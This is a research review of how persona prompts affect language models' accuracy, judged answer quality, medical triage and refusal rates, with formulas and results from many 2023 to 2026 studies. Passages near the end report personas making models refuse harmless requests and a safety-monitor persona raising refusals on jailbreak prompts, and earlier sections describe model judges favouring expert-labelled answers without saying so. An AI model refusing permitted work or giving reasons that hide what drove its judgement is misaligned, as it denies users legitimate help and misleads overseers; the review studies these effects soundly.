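Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023) conducted the largest survey of roles, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, and later reversed their conclusion. They collected 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and most of the rest were relationships, such as mother, friend or boss. They wrote prompts that used each role to describe the model ("You are a lawyer"), the person it was talking to, or the relationship between the two. As a control, they asked the questions with no role. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects.

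In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues tested three open models with 1.3 to 11 billion parameters and reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20% over the control. Their 2024 revision covered four model families and 2,410 questions, and none of the roles did significantly better than using no role. They changed the title to *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*.

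The results in the first version already gave reason to doubt that expertise caused the gain. Roles from the question's own field did not differ significantly from roles in other fields. They did slightly better on maths questions, while roles from other fields did better on politics. If the role of a friend helps as much as that of an economist, the likelier explanation is that the bare question was a poor prompt for those small models and almost any introduction would have helped.

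The revised result rules out large gains but not small ones. With 2,410 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and a difference must be larger to count as significant when 162 roles are tested than when one is. The result also covers only each role's average accuracy over all questions. Some roles may still suit some questions, but the researchers had little success predicting the best role for each question.

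### Three criteria for a persona

Averages are little help in deciding what a persona should change, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues set out three criteria and a measure for each. M(p, T) is a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and ∅ means no persona.

The first criterion is that an expert in the subject should do no worse than the model without a persona:

expertise advantage = M(expert, T) − M(∅, T), which should be zero or more.

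The criterion does not demand an improvement, because a good model should do its best without being told that it is an expert.

The second criterion is that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference. The measure takes the worst result in a set of irrelevant personas:

robustness = the lowest value of M(p, T) − M(∅, T) over all irrelevant personas p, which should be zero.

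Suppose a model scores 70% without a persona, 71% with a maths expert persona, and between 66% and 71% when given twelve different names. Its expertise advantage is +1 point (71 − 70), and its robustness is −4 points (66 − 70, using the lowest score among the names).

The third criterion, fidelity, is that relevant attributes should affect accuracy in the expected order. A persona with a college education should do better than one with only primary school, and an expert in the question's field should do better than an expert in an unrelated one. The measure is Kendall's τ, which compares the expected ranking of the personas with the observed one:

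τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Six education levels make 15 pairs. If 12 pairs come out in the expected order and 3 in reverse, τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match.

The researchers applied these measures to nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on maths, logic puzzles, common misconceptions and 14 subject areas from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models always generated the most probable next token, so the results did not vary between runs.

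Expert personas mostly met the first criterion. Accuracy improved or did not change significantly in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Most of these were cases of no significant change, which made up 55% to 92% of all tasks. In every model, expert personas improved accuracy or did not reduce it on history questions, but they reduced it or failed to improve it on physics and engineering questions.

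### Names and favourite colours

Irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", caused more trouble. The worst name or colour significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, usually lowering it. In the most extreme case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

The robustness measure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it is based on the worst of twelve names or six colours. Even if names had no real effect, one of them would score lowest by chance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also fitted a regression that estimates the average effect of each kind of persona across models and tasks. Names and colours still lowered accuracy significantly, and a favourite colour did slightly more harm than expertise in an unrelated field.

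Fidelity was inconsistent. The accuracy of the largest Llama and Gemma models often rose with the persona's education level, with a significant match in 51% to 88% of tasks, but this was not true of the Qwen models or most of the smaller ones. In most tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly between experts from the right field, a neighbouring one and an unrelated one. The regression found small trends in the expected direction. Each extra level of education added 0.7 percentage points, and each step closer to the question's field added 0.2.

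The researchers then tried three ways to make the models ignore irrelevant details. One added an instruction that such details should not affect the quality of the answer. Another had the model answer without a persona and then revise its answer in character, and the third combined the two. All three made the smaller models worse overall, but in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, they improved robustness and preserved the benefit of expert personas. For a developer who wants a named character for style, these methods are an easy precaution with a large model but risky with a small one.

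### Experts written for each question

*Principled Personas* also contains an early, very limited test of a prompt-writing model. Gemma-2-27B read each question and filled in the blank in "You are an expert in …" at one of three levels of detail. For a question about ancient Crete, the three levels might be history, ancient history and Minoan civilization. Each answering model then received the question with one of these personas.

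In the regression, each step towards a narrower speciality added about 0.8 percentage points to accuracy. The two more specialised kinds of expert persona brought significant gains over no persona, while the gains from broad experts and from fixed, hand-written ones were not significant. Llama-3.1-70B benefited most. With experts of the middle level, it improved in 37% of tasks and got significantly worse in none. The narrowest experts lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-27B, which had generated the personas, in 22% of tasks and raised it in half as many.

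It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the persona. "You are an expert in Minoan civilization" also names the question's topic, and "an expert in properties of the ceiling function" comes close to a hint about the method. For the answering models with only a few billion parameters, the hint comes from a much larger model. The experiment did not include a condition that names the topic without a persona, such as "This question concerns Minoan civilization", which would be needed to test this. The gains are therefore evidence that text written for each question can help a little, but weaker evidence that the expert identity helps.

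### Training a model to be less sensitive

Sensitivity to personas differs greatly between models, and part of the difference may come from how developers train them. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model whenever an automatic check finds its final answer correct. They summarise a model's sensitivity in a persona stability score:

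stability = accuracy with the worst persona / accuracy with the best persona

A score of 1 means the persona makes no difference. The researchers used 16 personas, including a maths expert, a kindergartener, a carpenter, a lawyer, and characters described simply as clever or dumb. None of the 16 was an empty prompt, so the score compares the personas with each other, not with having no persona.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, Llama models scored 0.50 at 1 billion parameters, 0.71 at 8 billion and 0.93 at 70 billion. Gemma 3 scores also rose with size, from 0.50 to 0.92. Qwen3 models were stable even when small, scoring 0.88 at 0.6 billion parameters and about 0.97 at 1.7 billion. Oh and colleagues attribute this stability to RLVR, since the largest Qwen3 model they tested had received such training and the smaller ones had learned from larger Qwen3 models, while the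 Llama models had not. But the families differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests a cause.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. They trained one on the questions alone and another with a randomly chosen persona before each question, which they call persona-mixed RLVR. Training rewarded both copies only for correct answers. None of the training personas appeared in the test. The table shows the copies' accuracy on MATH500, in per cent.

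| Model | Worst persona | Mean of 16 personas | Best persona | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 0.619 |
| RLVR | 34.0 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 0.675 |
| Persona-mixed RLVR | 41.0 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 0.818 |

(The published stability scores are slightly lower than the ratios of the accuracies shown.)

Plain RLVR raised accuracy for every persona but left a gap of almost 16 points between the best and worst. Mixing personas into the training halved that gap. The mean hardly changed and the best persona lost a point, so the benefit went to the personas that had done worst. The effect was much weaker on easy programming problems, which the training had not covered. The stability score was 0.741 before training, 0.721 after plain RLVR and 0.767 after persona-mixed training.

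A model can have a high stability score and still be inaccurate. When the researchers trained the model to imitate worked solutions instead, its stability score on MATH500 rose to 0.805, but its mean accuracy fell to 34.6%. Results became more similar across personas partly because the good personas became less accurate.

### The arithmetic of a narrowing gap

Oh and colleagues derive a formula to explain why rewarding correct answers should bring personas closer together. RLVR maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained and original models, the same measure that context distillation uses. A small b lets the model change a lot.

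Take one question and one persona, and let m be the probability that the original model answers correctly. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the best possible trained model multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/b). It leaves the wrong answers as they were, then rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to 1. Correct answers started with a total of m and wrong ones with 1 − m, so the new accuracy is

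a = e^(1/b)·m / (e^(1/b)·m + 1 − m)

With b = 0.5, the factor e^(1/b) is e², or about 7.39. Two personas with accuracies of 0.30 and 0.46, close to the worst and best for the untrained Llama model, then become

7.39 × 0.30 / (7.39 × 0.30 + 0.70) ≈ 0.76

7.39 × 0.46 / (7.39 × 0.46 + 0.54) ≈ 0.86

Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer, a/(1 − a), where a is accuracy, by the same factor for both personas. Accuracy cannot go above 1, so the stronger persona has less room to improve. The accuracy gap between the personas therefore narrows from 16 points to about 10, and the stability score rises from 0.65 to 0.88.

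The ratio of worst to best always rises under this formula, but the gap in points does not always shrink. For example, two very weak personas at 0.01 and 0.02 rise to about 0.07 and 0.13, so the gap grows from 1 point to 6.

The real model's accuracy was far below the formula's 76% and 86%. One reason is that the formula describes perfectly optimised training on the question being tested, whereas the real model was trained briefly on grade-school problems and tested on harder ones. Another is that the formula applies to single questions, not averages. If a model with an accuracy of 0.30 always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, then m is 1 or 0 for every question, the formula returns the same values, and accuracy stays at 0.30.

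The formula also assumes that the model trained with the persona in place. Plain RLVR teaches the model to favour reasoning styles that lead to right answers, but only among the styles it uses by default. A kindergartener persona shifts it towards styles it hardly practised. This would explain why plain RLVR did so little to narrow the gap, although the researchers present the separation of style from reasoning as a simplification, not a description of how models work.

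### What training for correct answers does to character

A model that scores the same under every persona might be ignoring them. Oh and colleagues checked this with PersonaGym, a test in which language models rate how well a model plays its persona. The rating for keeping a consistent identity fell from 3.19 before training to 3.06 after plain RLVR, and the rating for speaking in the character's manner fell from 2.44 to 2.13. After persona-mixed RLVR, the identity rating was 3.41 and the manner rating was 2.44, the same as before training.

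These losses are modest, and plain RLVR improved some other ratings, such as avoiding toxic replies. The researchers also asked a judge which of two models sounded more like a kindergartener while solving maths problems. The judge chose Llama 3.1 8B in 50.2% of comparisons and the RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B in 33.0%. The two models differ in size and family as well as training, so the PersonaGym ratings are better evidence of RLVR's effect.

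The persona-mixed version looks more useful for a system that changes persona from one question to the next, because it changes its manner when asked and loses less accuracy when the persona is a poor fit for the question. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model trained on one kind of maths.

### Tests on newer and larger models

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, many of them from 2024. Several papers from 2026 test newer or commercial models, but none includes the strongest models available at the end of that year.

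Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, asked six open models to answer MMLU questions as an expert in the subject. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy with an English persona on MMLU and on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked selection of MMLU questions.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert | MMLU-Redux, no persona | MMLU-Redux, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
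| Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 | 85.6 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1 | 61.8 | 53.9 | 52.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 58.9 | 45.8 | 46.7 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the benefit grows with model size, from nothing at 4 billion parameters to almost 2 points at 32 billion. *Principled Personas* also found that larger models made better use of expert personas written for each question. Even for Qwen3-32B, the persona lowered accuracy in 14 of MMLU's 57 subjects, while raising it in 34.

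The language of the persona could matter more than the persona itself. Zhuang and colleagues kept the questions in English and translated only the persona. A Khmer version cut Llama3-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 61.8% to 33.3%. A Chinese version lowered every Qwen3 model's accuracy by about 2 to 3 points compared with the English one, even though the models were trained on a large amount of Chinese.

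Putting the same persona into the prompt in eight languages at once raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78.2% to 84.7%, far more than any one version did alone. But repeating the persona in one language gave 81.5%, and the researchers did not test repeated text without a persona, so much of the gain may be unrelated to expertise.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the year's most favourable results in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4.1, on seven benchmarks. A prompt combining an expert role with a request to think step by step beat both the plain question and the step-by-step request alone in about two thirds of cases. The largest gain was 44 points.

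Khan and colleagues report only the best combination of role and prompt position for each model and benchmark, which inflates these figures. For most open models, that is the best of six results, from two roles in three positions. If roles had no effect and each result varied independently by 2 points, the best of the six would still appear to gain about 2.5 points on average. The researchers ran no significance tests and advise against reading much into small differences.

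The 44-point gain also looks like a marking error. It came from Gemma3-12B on algebra questions with five options. The model scored 20.9% with the plain question and 23.2% when asked to think step by step, close to the 20% expected from guessing. But it solved 86% of the problems in GSM8K, so it was unlikely to have been guessing at algebra. The marking program looked for the first suitable capital letter in the reply and could easily have misread answers in an unexpected format. If so, the role mostly changed how the model presented its answer.

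GPT-4.1's results are more typical. On five of the seven benchmarks, its accuracy with the best role from the researchers' list was between 1.2 points lower and 1 point higher than with the better of the two prompts without a role. On the other two, the best role raised accuracy by 2.4 points for algebra questions and 7.2 points for elementary science questions. When GPT-4.1 named its own role for the algebra benchmark, its accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 80.3% for the plain question. GPT-4o did slightly worse on the science questions with a role than without one.

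Other recent work found losses in accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that every expert persona tested lowered accuracy on MMLU. Irrelevant facts about the user can have a similar effect to an irrelevant name for the model. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open and commercial models on benchmark questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking. They compared prompts containing a user profile, past conversations, both, or neither, and report that profiles consistently lowered accuracy the most.

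### Why losses are larger than gains

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a persona that implies ignorance gives a capable model more new information than an expert persona does. Training has already taught the model to answer as well as it can, so an expert persona adds little. A model that plays an ignorant persona well will make more mistakes.

In Oh and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.3 70B on MATH500, 15 of the 16 personas scored between 70.8% and 72.6%. The maths expert scored 71.8%, and the carpenter was among the best at 72.6%. The remaining persona, described as dumb, scored 67.5%. Scores varied much more with the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, but the average persona was again closer to the best (3.5 points below it) than to the worst (almost 14 points above it).

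A persona can also make it harder for a model to give a usable answer. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to act as a poet, its accuracy on the algebra questions fell from 78.7% to 20.1%, which is what guessing would give. With a politician persona, it scored 79.5%. On general knowledge questions, the poet persona lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. The two roles don't imply such a large difference in algebra skill, so the poet replies may have contained verse that the marking program could not read or too little working to reach the answer. An application that expected a single letter would have much the same difficulty.

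Neither explanation accounts for the harm from names and colours, which imply nothing about ability and don't require a special format. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* suggests that any added instruction can interfere with what a model learned in pre-training. This could explain the small, scattered losses from irrelevant details, but the experiments with names and colours did not test it.

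For questions with a single right answer, the benefit of choosing a persona well is mostly in avoiding one that lowers accuracy, which an empty prompt also does. The exceptions are tasks that require seeing a problem as someone less able would. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested how well models could predict the difficulty of test questions for students. Personas of weak, average and good students had mixed and mostly small effects on overall accuracy, including for GPT-5. But GPT-4.1 became much better at recognising hard questions when it played a weak student. Its F1 score for them, which combines the share of hard questions it found with how often it was right when it labelled a question hard, rose from 0.189 to 0.575. The same persona made most models worse at recognising easy questions.

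## Judged comparisons of style, depth and safety under persona prompts

Most questions people ask an assistant have no answer key. A cardiologist persona may give a longer and more careful reply to someone with chest pain, but only a reader can decide whether the reply is better. Researchers therefore have the answers rated by people or by a model judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. In the largest such comparison, expert personas made answers more detailed but less clear, and the overall score hardly changed. Some personas also change how often a model refuses a request or tells a patient to seek emergency care. Many model judges favour long, technical and heavily formatted text, which expert personas tend to produce, so these ratings need careful reading.

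### What a judge's score can show

A judge either scores each answer alone or picks the better of two. Both methods measure the judge's impression of an answer. They work well for clarity and tone, but they measure correctness only as far as the judge can check it.

Model judges are also a rough substitute for human readers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five of them with human raters on 400 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench. This benchmark has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing and coding. With a simple prompt, the judges agreed with the humans on which answer was better, or that the two were tied, for 58% to 66% of the pairs.

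Soumik also built pairs of answers that differed only in a feature that should not matter, so that a fair judge would call a tie. The bias score is

bias = share of pairs where the judge picks the answer with the feature − share where it picks the other answer

A score of 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picks the answer with the feature. The table shows the scores for formatting, such as headings and lists, and for filler that only adds length.

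| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two human annotators preferred the formatted answer in 57% of 30 sampled pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in at least 73%. The judges also responded to content, choosing a complete answer over one that was cut short at least 88% of the time.

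Professional vocabulary can have a similar effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that each exaggerated one feature. In one example, a plain remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings, disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. General-purpose language models used as judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness.

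*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges also favoured answers labelled as an expert's work over those labelled as written by an unspecified human or a language model, and that their written reasons rarely mentioned the label. Hiding the system prompt from the judge may not solve this problem, because the judge can still see claims of expertise in the answer itself, such as "As a cardiologist".

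*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, by Hu, Rostami and Thomason, reports a case of such bias with personas. Mistral-7B scored, one at a time, answers it had written with and without a mathematician persona. It gave the persona's answer the higher score in 68 of 100 comparisons. But on MT-Bench's maths questions, a stronger judge gave Mistral 9.05 out of 10 without the persona and 6.10 with it. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral gave high scores to long, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong.

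### Thirty-eight expert roles

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested whether a role chosen for each question improves open-ended answers. They used 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and wrote prompts for 38 roles, from addiction counsellor to software architect. GPT-4o mini answered every question under four conditions:

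- no role, only a neutral instruction;
- a general expert prompt, such as "You are an expert economist";
- a role picked by embedding, a method that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then takes the role prompt closest to the question;
- a role picked by a hybrid method, in which the embedding search draws up a shortlist and another model, Gemini Flash, chooses from it.

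The last two are forms of per-question selection. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being told which prompt had produced them.

| Quality | No role | General expert | Embedding | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 3.986 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.896 | 3.923 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.725 | 4.780 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.780 | 4.809 |
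| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.514 | 4.550 |
| Correctness for the date | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.922 | 3.911 |
| Published average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.349 | 4.382 |

The hybrid method raised depth by 0.285 points, about half a standard deviation, and lowered clarity by 0.346. Its average score did not differ significantly from that with no role. The two conditions tie at 4.330 on the plain mean of the six scores. The published averages are slightly higher, perhaps because some questions had no score for date. The ranking therefore depends on how much a developer values depth, safety and clarity.

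Part of the trade-off may come from the prompts' instructions rather than the expert identity. Xiao and colleagues designed the 38 role prompts to encourage professional terminology, which would make answers harder to read whatever role the model played. The general expert prompt, which is closer to a bare identity, produced about two thirds of the hybrid method's gain in depth with about half of its loss in clarity. It also slightly lowered the safety score, whereas the written roles raised it, so telling the model it is an expert does not seem to be what made it more careful.

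Choosing the role well made a small difference. The hybrid method scored higher than embedding alone on every quality except correctness for the date, and its average score was 0.033 higher, a statistically significant difference. Xiao and colleagues explain that similarity search often finds a role from a neighbouring field. Embedding alone did significantly worse than using no role.

The type of question mattered more. Advisory questions ask what to do, as when someone has had chest pain for three days and wonders whether to worry. Conceptual questions ask for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. On the 850 advisory questions, the hybrid method averaged 4.403 and no role 4.376. On the 284 conceptual questions, no role led by 4.435 to 4.319. A developer who switched the hybrid method on only for advisory questions would get

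(850 × 4.403 + 284 × 4.435) / 1,134 ≈ 4.411

which is 0.02 points above using no role at all. On a five-point scale, few users would notice.

The hybrid method scored highest in medicine (4.457, against 4.394 with no role) and psychology (4.445 against 4.389), while prompts without a role scored highest in the other four subjects. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people with medical or psychological questions more often want structured advice and warnings, and that questions in the other subjects needed plain explanation.

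Answers with a role picked for the question were also substantially longer, and it is unclear how much this affected the scores. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers but strongly preferred formatted ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 may not share either preference. A more serious gap is that no condition asked for a more detailed answer without assigning a role. Such a prompt might have raised depth and lowered clarity just as much. The questions were also synthetic, and no people rated the answers.

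### Expert personas on smaller models

Hu and colleagues report bigger effects, in both directions. They wrote eight expert personas to match the categories of MT-Bench and four behavioural ones, such as a critic and a safety monitor. They wrote each persona at three lengths, from about 5 tokens ("You are a mathematician") to about 150. They also built a gate that decides when to switch persona behaviour on, but their measurements of the personas do not depend on it.

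They conclude that expert personas help with tasks that depend on format, tone and safety but impair recall of knowledge. With their longest personas, they report that scores out of 10 rose by 0.65 for extracting information from text and 0.60 for science questions, but fell by 0.65 for coding. The table shows how the matching expert persona changed the scores of three models in their full results.

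| MT-Bench category | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Roleplay | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
| Maths | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |
| Average | −0.03 | +0.23 | −1.58 |

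Qwen and Llama partly fit the conclusion, but Mistral got worse in every category, including writing and roleplay. Each category has only ten questions, so the error margins are wide. Qwen's coding score, for example, went from 7.40 ± 0.58 to 6.75 ± 1.0. None of Qwen's eight changes is as large as twice its combined error. Qwen's gain in extraction is 0.20 here but 0.65 in the paper's text, which also suggests that scores for single categories are unstable. Some changes in the other two models are too large to dismiss as noise, notably Llama's gain in extraction and Mistral's losses in maths and extraction.

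The judge, Qwen3-32B, scored each answer alone. Hu and colleagues had found that this method favours longer answers when a model judges itself, so they used side-by-side comparisons in both orders for self-judging. They still scored answers individually for MT-Bench, so some of the gains may reflect length and layout. In their example of better writing, a short email asking for feedback scored 7 and a longer one with a subject line and a numbered list scored 9. Many readers would agree, but the improvement was in layout and completeness.

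The matching expert also had little advantage over other personas. Qwen averaged 7.53 over the eight categories with the matching expert and 7.61 across all twelve personas. Llama averaged 7.46 and 7.42, and Mistral 7.16 and 7.36. Two other models, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, tended to improve at reasoning, coding and science under any persona, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the extra text rather than to expertise.

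### Whether personas damage knowledge

The claim about knowledge rests mainly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test used in many accuracy experiments. Accuracy fell from 71.6% with no added persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so chance does not explain a drop this large. The results by subject are less straightforward. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after adding the persona.

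| Subjects | Persona | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | Science expert | 68.3 → 68.3 | 58.9 → 45.1 | 50.9 → 48.4 |
| Humanities | Humanities scholar | 63.6 → 63.6 | 65.1 → 50.6 | 54.6 → 54.4 |
| Social sciences | Helpful assistant | 82.7 → 78.1 | 77.3 → 21.8 | 69.5 → 66.3 |
| Other | Helpful assistant | 76.4 → 70.7 | 74.2 → 68.0 | 67.1 → 66.4 |

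For half of the subject groups, social sciences and "Other", Hu and colleagues used a description of a helpful assistant instead of an expert persona. In these results, Qwen's whole decline came from those two groups, and its scores did not fall with the two expert personas. The baseline kept Qwen's default system prompt, which already calls it a helpful assistant. Qwen therefore lost about five points when given a longer description of the same role, and that loss is hard to attribute to expertise.

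Llama's 21.8% in social sciences is below the 25% that guessing would give. The test gave the model five worked examples and a question, then took as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability of coming next. This rules out misread written answers, a common cause of such low scores. Some other fault is likely, since the same persona left Llama at 68.0% on "Other", and a real loss of knowledge would probably not be so selective. A model that ranked one letter first for almost every question would score about 22%, but this would not explain why it happened in only one subject group.

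Hu and colleagues chose this scoring method to measure what a model knows separately from how well it follows a format. However, the most likely letter is not always the one a model would write. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in medical models that had to choose one of three letters. In routine cases, medical personas reduced the agreement between the most likely letter and the written one by about 20 percentage points in some smaller models.

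There is some evidence that personas can damage written answers. When Hu and colleagues asked Mistral for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, it correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one. Mistral's large drop in maths suggests that this was not an isolated error. The results show that long persona prompts can make small models less reliable, but establishing whether expertise itself blocks the recall of facts would require comparing each persona with neutral text of the same length.

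### Human raters

Abdullahi and colleagues provide the most useful human ratings. They gave medical models the persona of an emergency physician, an emergency nurse or a helpful assistant, or no persona, and asked them 466 questions designed to draw out unsafe medical advice. Three model judges, including GPT-5, ranked the answers. The judges often disagreed about individual questions but on average preferred the medical personas for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy.

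Three clinicians, all co-authors, then compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which persona wrote each answer. All three judges had earlier preferred the medical persona in 25 of the pairs and the non-medical persona in the other 25. When the clinicians were at least 50% confident, they chose the medical persona 77.5% of the time.

The researchers take this as support for the judges' verdicts on safety, but the clinicians' choices support the medical personas more than they support the model judges. A clinician who always agreed with the judges would have chosen the medical persona only half the time. If the confident choices were spread evenly over the two sets, the clinicians must have chosen it in at least 55% of the cases where every judge preferred the alternative (2 × 77.5 − 100).

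The clinicians also compared the reasoning behind decisions about how urgently patients needed care. They slightly preferred the reasoning produced under medical personas, but this means little because they reported low confidence in 95.9% of these ratings. If clinicians struggle to tell which explanation is better, a model judge's scores for clinical reasoning also deserve caution.

Other human ratings are fewer and less consistent. Salmi, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *A proof-of-concept study for patient use of open notes*, had a brain-cancer specialist and a patient rate answers to questions about one clinical note. GPT-4o did best when told to be an expert oncologist. The paper concludes that the persona significantly improved all three models tested, but one of its analyses found no significant differences between prompts or models. The two raters also often disagreed.

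*Comparative Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Orthodontic Patient Communication*, a blinded pilot on orthodontic advice, found that the model's persona had no significant effect on expert-rated quality (p = 0.36). The recipient's profile had a larger but still small effect. Developers may therefore find it more useful to describe the recipient in the prompt than to give the model a persona.

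Incze, Khademioore and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots*, found only three studies that compared roles. In one, answers to prompts framed for a health professional generally followed clinical guidelines more closely than answers to patient-style prompts, but on nutrition the patient-style prompts did better. In another, which collected just 20 answers from GPT-4, no role was consistently best for a mental health question, and some extreme roles led to unsafe advice.

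### Caution and refusals

Much of the gain in depth could be stylistic. Xiao and colleagues link it more to extra caveats, specialist terms and structure than to better facts. But personas can change more than style, since several experiments found that they also changed the decisions in answers.

Abdullahi and colleagues asked models whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. An emergency physician or nurse persona raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on emergency patients with a suspected stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack, but lowered it by about 10 points on routine cases.

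The medical personas also made the models label more cases as emergencies, seemingly by lowering their threshold for doing so. This change alone would improve results where most patients need emergency care and worsen them where few do, even if medical judgement did not improve. It affects which patients are sent to hospital as well as the tone of the answers, which is a reason to match the persona to the case. However, the researchers did not test a family doctor persona, which might have suited the routine cases.

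Describing the persona as "cautious" or "bold" did not reliably control how readily a model labelled cases as emergencies. In some models, a "cautious" emergency physician labelled more cases as emergencies than a "bold" one, but in others it labelled fewer. A developer who needs a particular level of caution would therefore have to measure the model's decisions.

Persona prompts can also substantially change how often a model refuses. Hu and colleagues' longest safety monitor persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, from 42 of 79 (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%). The shortest version, "You are a safety monitor", added about seven refusals, which could be chance.

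The long version also told the model to hold firm boundaries against harmful content, so it combined a persona with an instruction. The tested model judged whether each of its own replies was a refusal. These tests used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Other experiments show why harmless requests matter too. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a persona were at first more likely than the same models without one to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. As conversations went on, they handled harmful requests more like the models without a persona. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments with language models and found that both of its personas sharply reduced refusals when the task was to divide resources between social groups. A change in refusals can distort a comparison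 of answers, because one condition then includes answers to questions that the model refused in the other.

The size of these effects may depend on the model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and counted refusals of harmless classification tasks. Personas affected refusals less in more capable models, and the researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated such effects. The personas described social groups and gave no instructions about safety, so a capable model might still respond strongly to a safety monitor prompt.

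## The theory of choosing a prompt for each question

In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, a developer who used the chosen role only for advisory questions would have gained about 0.02 points on a five-point scale. The gain might be larger with other prompts and questions. It depends on how accurate each prompt is on each question, so let a(s, x) be the probability that the model answers question x correctly under system prompt s. We use a probability because the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

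### The most that choosing can gain

The best fixed prompt scores

F = max over s of [average over x of a(s, x)]

and the best possible choice for each question scores

V = average over x of [max over s of a(s, x)]

V is never lower than F, because the best prompt for each question does at least as well on that question as the best fixed prompt, and averaging over the questions preserves this. The gain from choosing, V − F, is the average amount by which the best fixed prompt falls short of the best prompt for each question. It is zero when one prompt is best, or tied for best, on every question.

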